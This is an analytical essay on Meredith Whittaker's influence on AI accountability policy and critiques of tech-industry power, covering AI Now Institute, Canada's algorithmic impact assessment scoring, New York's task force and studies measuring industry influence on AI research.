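# Meredith Whittaker's influence on AI accountability and the critique of tech power

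## Whittaker's career and the people and institutions around her

Meredith Whittaker is the president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. She also co-founded the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that sell it. She spent thirteen years at Google, where she helped organise a walkout of about 20,000 employees in 2018. She has also advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition.

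Three ideas recur in her work. The accountability gap is the separation between those who build and deploy AI systems and those harmed by them, who often cannot see, contest or get redress for a decision. Industry capture is the dependence of AI research on a few companies for money, data and computing power, which shapes what researchers study and say. AI as surveillance is her claim that current AI grows out of the mass collection of personal data and extends it.

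Many people now make arguments like Whittaker's, and some of them once worked with her. It is hard to tell how much she influenced them, and dates and job titles matter more to that question than one might expect.

### From Google to Signal

Whittaker joined Google in 2006 with a degree in rhetoric and English literature, and later led product and engineering teams. She founded the company's Open Research group, which worked with academics and open-source developers on privacy, security and net neutrality (whether internet providers treat all traffic alike), and later on the social consequences of AI. She also co-founded M-Lab, a platform that measures internet connections worldwide and publishes the results. According to her profile at the AI Now Institute, it is now the world's largest source of open data on internet performance. One can already see a later argument of hers in M-Lab, which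 let outsiders check a provider's claims about its own network against data that someone else had collected.

Her break with Google was public and took more than a year. In 2018 over three thousand employees signed a petition she had written against Project Maven, a contract under which Google was developing machine vision for the US military's drone programme. Google did not renew the contract. Then the *New York Times* reported that Andy Rubin, the former head of Android, had received a $90 million payout after allegations of sexual harassment. Employees walked out in protest against the payout and, Silicon Republic reported in 2019, against a rule that sent people who accused executives into arbitration. Whittaker was one of seven organisers who signed the published demands, though some accounts wrongly describe her as the walkout's only leader. Google met some of the demands.

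In the spring of 2019 Whittaker joined the employees who objected when Google put Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, on a new AI ethics board. Google scrapped the board. She told Silicon Republic that by then executives had excluded her and threatened her with demotion in retaliation for the walkout. She left Google in July to work full-time on AI Now. In the same interview she called for regulation, but put at least as much weight on workers having enough power to push back every time the behaviour returns.

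AI Now grew out of a 2016 symposium that Whittaker led with Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, and organised with the Obama White House. The two launched the institute at New York University (NYU) in November 2017. Crawford said at the time that people were treating the use of AI in health care, education and criminal justice as a purely technical problem, and that sociologists, lawyers and historians should study it too. Both founders drew salaries from companies whose products the institute examined. That fits poorly with the idea of industry capture, but it also means that Whittaker had experienced the dependence she described. She left her company job in 2019, while Crawford still has hers.

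Whittaker testified before Congress twice in this period. In June 2019, weeks before she left Google, she asked a House committee for whistleblower protections for tech workers because, she said, the public often has no other way to learn how companies deploy AI systems. In January 2020 she told another House committee that bias was not the core problem with facial recognition. She warned that companies could pass a technical audit and use it to justify a system that outsiders could not inspect, and she called for a halt to the technology's use.

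Whittaker joined the FTC in November 2021 and left in September 2022 to become Signal's first president. In that role she has warned about AI agents, which are systems that take actions for a user across programs and accounts, and has rejected warnings that AI could cause human extinction. She has also sat on the board of the German media company Hubert Burda Media since July 2025.

### The people who worked with her

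Crawford, AI Now's director of research, is the clearest example of someone who came to the institute with her own ideas. In 2012, five years before it launched, she and the researcher danah boyd published "Critical Questions for Big Data", and in 2013 she was giving talks on hidden biases in large data sets. After her time at the institute, she published *Atlas of AI* (2021), a book on the politics of AI and its harm to the planet. She also worked with the artist Vladan Joler on *Calculating Empires*, a large visual history of technology and power that won a European Commission art prize in 2024. Her influence in these works comes through books and museums rather than government.

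Rashida Richardson came to AI Now from the New York Civil Liberties Union, where in December 2017 she was writing about New York City's attempt to deal with discrimination by algorithms. As AI Now's director of policy research, she edited *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a "shadow report" in which outsiders addressed the questions before the city's official task force on automated decisions. With Crawford and Jason Schultz, a law professor at NYU, she wrote "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions", on how civil rights violations by police departments end up in the data behind predictive policing systems. After fellowships elsewhere, she joined the White House science office in July 2021 as a senior policy adviser on data and democracy, then moved to the FTC in 2022 as an attorney adviser.

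Schultz stayed in legal academia. His documented part in AI Now is as a co-author of "Dirty Data", of a 2019 report on lawsuits over governments' use of algorithms, and of the institute's 2018 framework for algorithmic impact assessments, which review a system's likely effects before a public body uses it.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who went to the Commission with Whittaker, now run AI Now together. Before joining AI Now in 2019, Kak worked on net neutrality and privacy for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and advised India's telecoms regulator. She became AI Now's director of global policy and edited a collection on regulating biometrics. Myers West, who has a doctorate in communication, was a research scholar at AI Now and worked on labour, platform accountability and the history of the tech industry.

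On 19 November 2021, Lina Khan, the antitrust scholar who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced the appointment of three people who came directly from AI Now. The FTC announcement lists Whittaker as Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence to the Chair, and Kak and Myers West as senior advisers on AI. They were to work with Olivier Sylvain, a law professor from Fordham University, and the agency's technologists in an "informal AI Strategy Group". Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) took the hires as a likely sign of more regulatory attention to technologies such as facial recognition. Richardson, a fourth person from AI Now to join the agency, had left the institute well before and came by way of the White House. Crawford and Schultz were not among the appointees.

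It is much less clear what the three worked on. The agency described the job as "insight and advice on emerging technology issues" and did not connect any of them with a particular case or rule. Advisers in an informal group do not bring cases or vote on rules, and they rarely sign their advice. Whittaker was there for less than ten months. The appointment shows that the chair of a powerful regulator wanted to hear from her, but crediting her with anything the Commission then did would require other evidence.

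Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of critical systems, joined AI Now after Whittaker had moved to Signal and is now its chief AI scientist. In April 2025 she published a report on the national security risks of weakened AI safety frameworks, and that August *TIME* put her on its list of influential people in AI. Engineers in other fields have long had rigorous ways to assess risk, and she wants AI companies held to them.

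### From annual reports to campaigns

In its first years AI Now, like other university centres, held symposia and published an annual report. The 2017 report made ten recommendations, including that developers run trials of AI systems before release and that core public agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education stop using "black box" systems whose workings outsiders cannot examine.

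The institute's work always included some activism. In September 2019, soon after Whittaker began working there full-time, it drew up ten questions on ethics and equity for students to ask tech companies that were trying to recruit them. This was a campaign tactic, and it fit what she was saying about workers' power. The institute published its shadow report on New York's task force three months later.

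AI Now changed more after 2021, when it left the university and became an independent nonprofit. Kak became its executive director in 2022 and later shared the job with Myers West. The institute's 2023 report argued that reform of the tech sector has to start with the concentration of power in it. In May 2025, Kak testified in the House against a proposed ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws. In July, the institute launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to counter the Trump administration's plan, which it called industry-backed.

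The AI Now Institute then took up data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI companies train and run their models. The stated aim of its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, published on 1 April 2026, is "stopping, slowing, and restricting" their construction in the United States. The institute wrote it for organisers and policymakers, mainly in places that do not have a data center yet. For each issue, it sets out a "North Star", the strongest measure it can identify, followed by weaker protections for places that cannot achieve the strongest. It also grades existing and proposed laws as very strong, strong or weak.

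The institute advises in its toolkit that rules on water, energy and air quality can limit the damage a data center does, and can also be used to restrict construction itself. This tactical advice would look odd in a university report, because it comes from people who have already decided which outcome they want. There is nothing improper about that, but the toolkit's account of the harms (depleted water, pollution, higher energy bills, jobs that do not arrive) is best read as a case for one side. Readers who want an estimate of what a given data center costs or brings in will need another source.

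On 19 October 2026 AI Now and More Perfect Union, a progressive media organisation, held the People's AI Assembly at Webster Hall in New York. The sign-up page, AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union's *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*, is marked "Paid for by More Perfect Union Events", so More Perfect Union bore at least some of the cost. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* that the queue went round the block and included students with "no data center" signs, worried parents and some employees of the AI companies. The evening opened with a video of tech executives, which the crowd booed.

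In a conversation with the actress Ilana Glazer, New York City mayor Zohran Mamdani said he would press Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Hochul had already imposed a pause by executive order, the first statewide pause by a governor, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Her order halts new projects that would draw more than 50 megawatts until a state department finishes an environmental review. The bill would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and require data centers above 5 megawatts to meet renewable energy and labour standards. It would also put the pause into law, so that a later governor could not simply rescind it. Opponents say such pauses would hand China the lead in AI. Mamdani replied that talk of an arms race pushes every humane concern aside.

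A mayor made a public promise on AI Now's stage, but it is less clear how much credit AI Now can claim for the policy behind it. Food & Water Watch's *How We Pressed Pause on Data Centers in New York* credits that environmental group and its allies, who say they got the bill through both chambers in seven months. Campaign groups tend to credit themselves, but the dates are harder to dispute. The governor's order followed the bill and dates from mid-July at the latest, so their campaign must have begun by about December 2025, well before the toolkit came out. Mamdani also named a similar ban in Norway as the inspiration for the city's one-year ban on generative AI in schools, which covers pupils up to the eighth grade and limits older ones to a few pilot programmes.

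### Whose network is it?

The ties between Whittaker and the people and institutions around her do not by themselves show that she built all this. She co-founded the institute, and she and the two people who now run it joined the FTC on the same day. Kak sits on the board of the Signal Foundation, where Whittaker is president, and served on Mamdani's transition team. Khan, who hired all three, spoke at the Assembly after Mamdani had picked her to lead the city's Economic Development Board. Berliner Festspiele's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026), a biography on the Berlin arts organisation's website, credits her work with helping to "shape global tech policy and shift the public narrative". Such biographies usually come from the speaker's own office, so this one is better evidence of how she presents her work than of its effects.

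Almost every part of this picture would look the same if Whittaker had been one able person among several. Crawford was writing about the politics of data before AI Now existed. Richardson and Kak had each worked on technology policy for years, and they later wrote a prize-winning paper together, on police databases of suspects, without Whittaker. Khan made her name in antitrust and did not need anyone to persuade her that large tech companies have too much power. At the Assembly she attacked the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate on safety, as one would expect from her career. The writer Naomi Klein, another of the speakers, described opposition to AI as resistance to "oligarch power" in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026). That sounds like Whittaker, but Klein has been criticising corporate power since the 1990s.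 Even within AI Now, the data center campaign seems closer to Crawford's book on planetary costs than to anything Whittaker has written about surveillance, though this too is only a resemblance.

The record supports crediting Whittaker with influence on the AI Now Institute's work until about 2022, but the evidence is thin after that. Without her and Crawford, the others would have had no institute to join, and the FTC appointments came while she was its faculty director. The toolkit and the Assembly are the work of Kak, Myers West and their staff. The institute's *Press* page lists eighteen items between 8 October and 10 November 2026, the busiest weeks around the Assembly. Their headlines and summaries mention ten of the institute's people, from the two directors to a fellow who works only on data centers, but not Whittaker.

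Whittaker no longer runs AI Now, but she is its chief advisor and still writes with the people who run it. The institute's website lists a February 2026 contribution by her on open source. Her next most recent piece listed there is "The Steep Cost of Capture", a 2021 essay on the industry's hold over AI research. The list is incomplete, since it omits a 2024 *Nature* article on "open" AI systems that she wrote with Myers West and a third author.

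## The accountability gap and its uptake in public policy

The accountability gap was the easiest of Whittaker's ideas for a government to act on because AI Now paired it with a procedure. The institute published the procedure in April 2018 and its fullest account of the gap in December 2018.

### What AI Now meant by the gap

Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AI Now Report 2018* that the gap between AI's makers and the people it harms was growing. They blamed weak regulation, a concentrated industry, poor governance inside companies, the companies' power over the people they serve, and a cultural divide between engineers and the people who live with their systems. They also blamed trade secrecy and the habit of launching a product first and leaving its social consequences to the legal department.

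Their clearest case is Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week from the state. In 2016 an assessor used a new program, and its proprietary algorithm allotted her 32 hours. Nobody explained the cut or gave her a chance to contest it. Hundreds of other disabled people also lost hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and won a ruling that the system was erroneous and unconstitutional, but too late to undo much of the harm. In Houston, teachers sued over software that the school district used in deciding whom to promote or dismiss. No district employee could explain or reproduce its results.

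Cases like these are good evidence that an accountability gap exists, but not that it was growing, because they all come from a single year.

Whittaker and her co-authors also used a narrower phrase, "regulatory accountability gap", for what happened after a self-driving Uber killed a woman near Phoenix in March 2018. The backup driver took the blame, although Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking, and Arizona had no rules for such a case. The phrase is close to an older idea in philosophy. Helen Nissenbaum had written about the erosion of accountability in computing as early as 1996, and in 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine learns its own behaviour, so that no human controls it well enough to deserve the blame. Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible, whereas AI Now mostly objected that those who were responsible escaped the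 consequences.

That difference explains the remedies Whittaker and her colleagues proposed. They wanted companies to waive trade secrecy when selling to governments, and outside experts to audit important systems and publish their findings. Their first recommendation was to give the existing regulators of health, education, welfare and other fields more power over AI. They doubted that "a national AI safety body" would know enough about any of those fields.

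### A procedure for public agencies

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, 2018) sets out what a public agency should do before it adopts an automated decision system.

The agency first publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system". This definition determines which systems the public will hear about. It needs to be narrow enough that the agency doesn't have to assess a spell-checker, but broad enough that it can't leave out the software that assigns children to schools. The agency then gives public notice of each system it has or wants, including the system's purpose, reach and timetable.

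The agency then carries out a self-assessment, working out how the system could be inaccurate or biased, which communities it could hurt, and what to do about that. It writes this up in enough detail for experts to check, with a plain summary for everyone else. It also plans how outside researchers will get access to the system once it is running, so that the agency is not the only one assessing it.

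All of this happens before the agency commits to a system, and the public can comment on it. If the agency has hidden a system or assessed it badly, and does not correct this after the comment period, people can go to an oversight body or directly to court. Reisman and his co-authors wanted such a challenge to be able to stop the agency from using the system. The agency repeats the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

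The procedure covers gifts as well as purchases because the data analysis company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After a journalist revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

Reisman and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal drew on earlier models. US federal agencies already had to write environmental impact statements, which had not solved environmental degradation but had, by many accounts, made officials more sensitive to it. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst had proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing in 2017. European data protection law already required an assessment for risky uses of personal data. By their account, though, the European law did not provide for publication, built-in outside review or a way for individuals to challenge the result.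 AI Now's proposal included these three features, so they are the ones to look for in any policy that might be based on it.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has an assessment with the same name. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since April 2019, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before putting an automated decision system into production.

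The assessment is an online questionnaire. The version described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add points for managing the risk. Take an invented system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit, and suppose that the department's answers come out like this:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Invented score |
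|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The benefit system scores 90 points out of 169, or 53%, which puts it at Level III (high impact). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, Level III covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers 76% or more. The department also earns mitigation points, up to a maximum of 77, for measures such as consultation, audit trails and an appeals process. If it earns at least 80% of them, or 62 points, the system's risk score falls by 15%, from 90 to 76.5. That is 45% of the maximum, which moves the system down to Level II.

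The drop matters because a human has to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, as Bitar, Hall and Deshaies explained in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, but not at Level II. The department answers all the questions itself. If it does not know an answer, the official instructions are to pick the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question keeps the system's risk score down.

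Canada's procedure has the self-assessment and public notice that AI Now asked for, but its other safeguards are weaker than AI Now proposed. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at Level II and above need outside review, but the department chooses the reviewers, and at Levels II and III one expert is enough. AI Now wanted a public comment period, whereas Canada's questionnaire gives up to 10 points for consultation. People can contest a decision about themselves, but AI Now also wanted them to be able to contest the assessment.

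Canada very likely got the idea for its Algorithmic Impact Assessment from AI Now. The Treasury Board's page on the tool credits consultations with academia and civil society but does not name the institute. *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 workshop paper by Corriveau, an adviser at the Treasury Board, does not name it either. But Corriveau's stated goals include increasing the "capacity to evaluate" automated decision systems and opening them to external review, which closely matches what AI Now wrote that year about a tool of the same name.

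The scoring, however, seems to have originated within the Canadian government. The Government of Canada's (2018) draft white paper on responsible AI also does not mention AI Now. According to its version history, officials removed an appendix with a "risk test" on 21 November, evidently in 2017, because it belonged in a directive. AI Now published its framework about five months later. Most likely, Canadian officials already wanted a risk score and then borrowed a name and some aims from AI Now, but the case for borrowing rests on resemblance.

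Departments were slow to comply. Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, noted early signs of trouble. At the time of the third review, Bitar and colleagues counted five published assessments, some published after the system was already running. They attributed the low number to the pandemic, to departments that may not have known about the rules, and to an exemption for systems from before April 2020. The Treasury Board had not disciplined anyone.

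*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reported that there were 22 algorithmic impact assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, uses them as his main public source on that department's systems. An unusually detailed document published with one assessment helped him and others discover that travel history and country of origin affect how a system sorts applicants. Lawyers who know this can challenge it, which slightly narrows the accountability gap for some of Tao's clients.

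### New York's task force

In New York, AI Now's link to the city's task force on automated decision systems was Whittaker herself, who became a member in 2018. AI Now's framework cannot have led to the task force, because the city council voted to set it up in December 2017, four months before the framework came out. If anything, the city influenced the framework at first, since Reisman and colleagues used the city's purchasing process as their model.

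Its job was to recommend how the city should disclose and check the systems its agencies used. By spring 2019, members were complaining in public that the city would not tell them what those systems were. The official report, published that November, recommended a central structure to oversee the agencies' systems but did not list them. The mayor created a post for an algorithms officer. Several members were openly dissatisfied.

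The following month, AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes*, the shadow report that Richardson edited. Publishing an alternative suggests that the institute did not regard the official report as its own. The claim that AI Now shaped the city's policy rests on Whittaker's seat, not on any citation in the official report. The shadow report suggests that the seat gave her little influence and that the city could still withhold information she needed.

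### From assessments to audits

Scholars credited AI Now more openly than officials did. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Moss, Metcalf and colleagues, 2021) cited the 2018 framework and Selbst's 2017 article for the view that assessments could help to anticipate and reduce harm. By the end of 2023, rules on impact assessments were widespread enough for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, to compare state, federal and international versions in *Assessing the Assessments* (2023), though this does not establish that AI Now was responsible for their spread.

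The closest scholarly parallel to the phrase "accountability gap" is the title of a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They proposed that companies audit their own systems during development, in five stages. The auditors define the system's purpose and possible social effects, map the people involved, collect documents on the data and the model, test for failures, and weigh the results against the company's stated principles before release. Raji and her co-authors drew on practices in aerospace, medical devices and finance, where internal audits have a long history.

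In AI Now's 2018 report, Whittaker and colleagues wrote that ethical codes can help close "the AI accountability gap" only if companies build them into the development process and enforceable mechanisms answerable to the public support them. Raji and her co-authors worked out the first condition in detail, but an internal audit cannot meet the second. The shared phrase makes it plausible that AI Now influenced their work, but their method comes from older industries.

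Internal audits also face the main objection to these policies, which is that they turn into paperwork controlled by the organisation under assessment. Reisman and colleagues warned in 2018 that their own procedure "could become a checkbox". Selbst, whose earlier proposal they had credited, later identified a more basic problem. His *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* points out that only the creators of a system have the expertise and information that an assessment needs. Companies will therefore always have some discretion over it, and regulators will need their willing cooperation. Publication helps, as Tao's experience shows, but outsiders can only read what the department chose to write down.

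AI Now itself moved away from audits. In 2023, after Whittaker had left for Signal, the institute published "Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits", which argued that audits can strengthen the companies they examine and distract from the question of whether a system should exist at all. This was a change of emphasis more than a reversal, since the 2018 framework already allowed for the conclusion that an agency should not use a system. But in 2018 AI Now had asked for third-party audits without much concern about who would benefit. Whittaker warned Congress about audits in January 2020, before the institute made its case at length, which is some evidence that she helped lead the change.

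### The Illinois audit law

Lawmakers continued with an approach that AI Now had moved away from. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028.

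The audit duty in SB 315 is close to what AI Now asked for in 2018, when it wanted third-party experts to examine important systems. An independent auditor is also a better answer to the paperwork objection than a questionnaire that a department fills in about itself. But AI Now wanted regulators to look at how a school district or a welfare office uses a system, and it argued against rules organised around the technology. SB 315 instead applies the duty to a few developers because of what they build, so an audit could succeed without anyone looking at a case like Tammy Dobbs's.

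A closer precedent for Illinois's audits is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024 that would have required yearly third-party audits of frontier developers. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which belongs to the AI-safety mainstream, the researchers, funders, institutes and company teams who treat catastrophe or loss of control from advanced AI as a central problem. The evidence that Illinois drew on SB 1047 is also only resemblance, but the resemblance is much closer because both measures put the same duty on the same kind of company. Illinois probably owes its audits to people Whittaker disagrees with, and it adopted them three years after AI Now had argued for moving beyond audits.

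## Industry capture and AI as surveillance in research and policy

Whittaker made her main case about industry capture in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), a six-page essay published in a computing magazine as she was joining the FTC. The essay begins with the sources of AI's progress and ends with a warning that the public could lose independent knowledge of AI's harms just when it needs it most.

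### The argument of the essay

In 2012 a program called AlexNet beat its rivals at recognising objects in photographs, and the technology industry began to invest heavily in similar systems. In Whittaker's view, the methods behind this boom were mostly old, but the amount of data and computing power had grown, and a few large companies held most of both.

Academics who wanted to work on this kind of AI then needed the companies' machines, data or money. According to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, a 2021 summary of the essay, Whittaker points to company-sponsored doctorates, company offices on campus, and a partnership in which Amazon and the National Science Foundation were to define "fairness". People who rely on a company in this way have reason to choose topics it likes and to criticize its products less. The company doesn't have to order them to, although Google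 did tell some of its own scientists in 2020 to "strike a positive tone" in their AI research.

Whittaker compares the tech industry's influence on research to that of the US military during the Cold War, when it funded a great deal of American science. She argues that the military shaped what universities studied and punished scientists who objected, and that tech companies had begun to treat their critics in much the same way.

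In 2020 a national commission on AI, which Whittaker describes as "populated by tech executives", called for "democratizing" access to AI research. The computers that researchers would share belong largely to the same few companies, so she expected most of the public money to go to them. This comes close to regulatory capture, in which public rules come to serve the companies they should restrain.

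Whittaker's claim that AI relies on old methods is the easiest part of her argument to attack. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a new technique in 2017, although it came from Google, which supports her point about dependence. A 2025 blog post named after her essay, *The steep cost of capture*, raises two more objections. Newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral built leading models without decades of private user data. And if familiar methods keep improving with more computing power, then buying computing power is a sensible way to make progress. Whittaker put the word "advances" in quotation marks in 2021, which is hard to defend after AI's results in mathematics in 2026. But the rest of her argument doesn't require doubting those advances, because researchers can depend on a few companies for technology that works very well, and probably depend on them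 more if it does.

### Surveillance and "open" AI

The view of AI as surveillance follows from the same premise about data. Several of these companies had so much data because their business was recording what people did online and using those records to sell advertising. In a Slate interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker describes AI as statistical systems trained on data that companies "gathered through surveillance, or some variant of the surveillance business model". The companies then present these systems as fit to make important decisions, often about the people whose data they collected.

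Whittaker's description of AI as surveillance fits targeted advertising and face recognition better than it fits language models, which learned mostly from books and public web pages. The description has become more accurate because people now type their worries and plans directly into companies' chatbots.

In a 2024 *Nature* article, Whittaker, Myers West and David Gray Widder argued that so-called open AI leaves the industry's concentration in place, even though anyone can download the published models. They examined the model, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power that a large AI system requires. They saw real benefits in being able to inspect a downloaded model, reuse it and build on it. But someone who downloads a model still can't train a rival without the data and the computers. The publisher may also gain, because outsiders who build with a company's free tools produce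 work that fits that company's products.

DeepSeek's January 2025 model launch counts against these arguments. The AI Now Institute (2025) acknowledges that the Chinese company's model was comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. DeepSeek also let people download the model, and a model that runs on someone's own machine can answer questions without any company seeing them. Whittaker treats concentration and surveillance as one problem, but openness may reduce surveillance considerably while doing little about concentration.

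### Measuring dependence and distortion

The essay claims that academics depend on the companies and that this dependence distorts what they study and say. Researchers can test these two claims separately.

Research in natural language processing provides good evidence for the first. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 100 of the 829 papers from a leading 2022 conference. They recorded the datasets, pretrained models and previous best scores each paper relied on, and traced models built on other models back to the original. Of the 100 papers, 87 used a pretrained model, and companies had made nearly all of those models. Most of the datasets, models and scores from 2022 had an industry author, compared with only 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive.

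Aitken and colleagues conclude that researchers rely on industry work at least three times as much as one would expect. The excess is probably smaller, because the archive as a whole is a low baseline. At the conference itself, 44 of the 100 papers had an industry author, and leading papers tend to build on other leading papers. Even so, it is hard to see how a university group could have published there without using something a company had made. Aitken and colleagues also cite an estimate that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

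They say that none of this proves capture. To prove it, someone would have to show that researchers would have asked different questions, or discussed their results differently, without the companies. They suggest comparing periods or subfields where industry has a large presence with those where it has little.

In a much larger study from December 2025, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, used the acknowledgements to identify funders, and tracked about four million citations to and from the papers. The industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers.

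| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None stated | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The gap in the medians is large, but some of the other findings are weaker than they appear. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% of publicly funded ones. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The industry-funded group has an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 papers had at least 570 citations each, so a paper in that group needed at least 570 citations to count as high-impact. The publicly funded group is far larger and has an h-index of 893, so its papers needed at least 893. Gnewuch and Ruas also find a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and interpret it as explaining 13.3% of the variation, but the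 share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

Their title also mentions "greater insularity". Industry-funded papers do cite one another more than the average paper cites them, by two percentage points, but the equivalent gap is even larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded ones.

Company funding is associated with more attention, but the study can't show why. Companies may choose strong researchers, or they may fund tools that everyone then has to cite. The study also misses much of researchers' dependence on companies, because acknowledgements often omit free computing time and access to models.

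Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, tried to track ideas instead of papers by measuring how often a phrase in one paper's abstract reappears in the abstracts of papers that cite it. The phrases that spread most readily were distributed about evenly among papers from large tech companies, universities and collaborations between the two. They conclude that describing the field as dominated by Big Tech is too simple. This is a fair point against the idea that companies supply the field's thinking, but counting phrases would not detect criticism that researchers never wrote down.

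*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the distortion in the second claim can occur without dishonesty. A company funds those scientists, from a varied and honest group, whose topics or methods suit it. They publish more, win promotion and become editors and reviewers, so the field shifts toward the company's interests without anyone changing their mind.

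The closest thing to a test of industry capture comes from social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Of these, 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but such ties were visible in only 20% of the papers. If the companies had no effect on topics, ties should have been about equally common in each topic. That held for three of five topics, but ties were unusually common in work on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in work on how the platforms themselves operate.

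This is the pattern we would expect if Whittaker is right, and it involves some of the companies she has in mind. But it concerns research topics in a neighbouring field, and the data don't show whether the companies changed researchers' interests or just supported people whose interests already suited them. There is strong evidence that AI research depends on industry, but the case that this dependence has distorted findings still rests mostly on analogy.

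There is also a reasonable case for industry funding. Aitken and colleagues cite earlier research in which industry-funded academics published more and said the funding let them study more novel questions. Meta's free software library PyTorch is now a standard tool in the field. Giziński and colleagues cite an argument that company partners, who care less about theory, can push academics towards experiments that existing theory would not suggest. Because some data exist only inside companies, even Bak-Coleman and his co-authors don't want to separate universities from industry completely. They ask for disclosure, ethical review and access for independent researchers.

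### Who cites Whittaker

Citations show that Whittaker has a clear place in this literature but shares it with others. Aitken, Giziński, Gnewuch and their co-authors all cite both her essay "The Steep Cost of Capture" and "The Grey Hoodie Project" by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla. "The Grey Hoodie Project" compares large tech companies' funding of AI academics with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. It was circulating by 2020, a year before Whittaker's essay.

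Gnewuch and Ruas cite Whittaker several times in their introduction for the idea that company incentives determine which questions seem worth asking. They cite the Abdallas for the finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had an author with financial ties to a large tech company. Whittaker gave these researchers a reason to measure industry influence, which others had already begun to do.

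Citations of Whittaker may also be slightly better evidence of influence than citations of the Abdallas. Mohamed Abdalla co-wrote the Aitken study, and the December 2025 study has four authors, three of whom have published with him. None of these researchers had the same reason to cite Whittaker. In research on how people use computers, *Capital and CHI* (2025) cites her essay in developing a theory of "technological capture". But the 2026 study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues cites the Abdallas and not her.

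*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) lists "industry capture" among the ways AI could harm research on search engines, and quotes AI Now on the concentration of power. Mitra works at Microsoft Research, so the phrase is also used inside the industry. Microsoft's tolerance of this shows that it does not silence every critic, although a book chapter does the company little harm.

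### Capture as an argument for regulation

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites industry capture as a reason to regulate AI risks, including ones that have not yet occurred. It argues that its opponents' demand for strong evidence of harm before governments act favours companies, because companies do or fund much of the research and choose what to disclose. Its example is an article in which seventeen researchers called for evidence-based policy without listing business affiliations that five of them had.

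Their solution depends on distinguishing rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from rules that make developers register systems, report incidents and accept outside assessments. Uncertainty can be a good reason to delay the limits, but not the other rules, because they produce the missing evidence.

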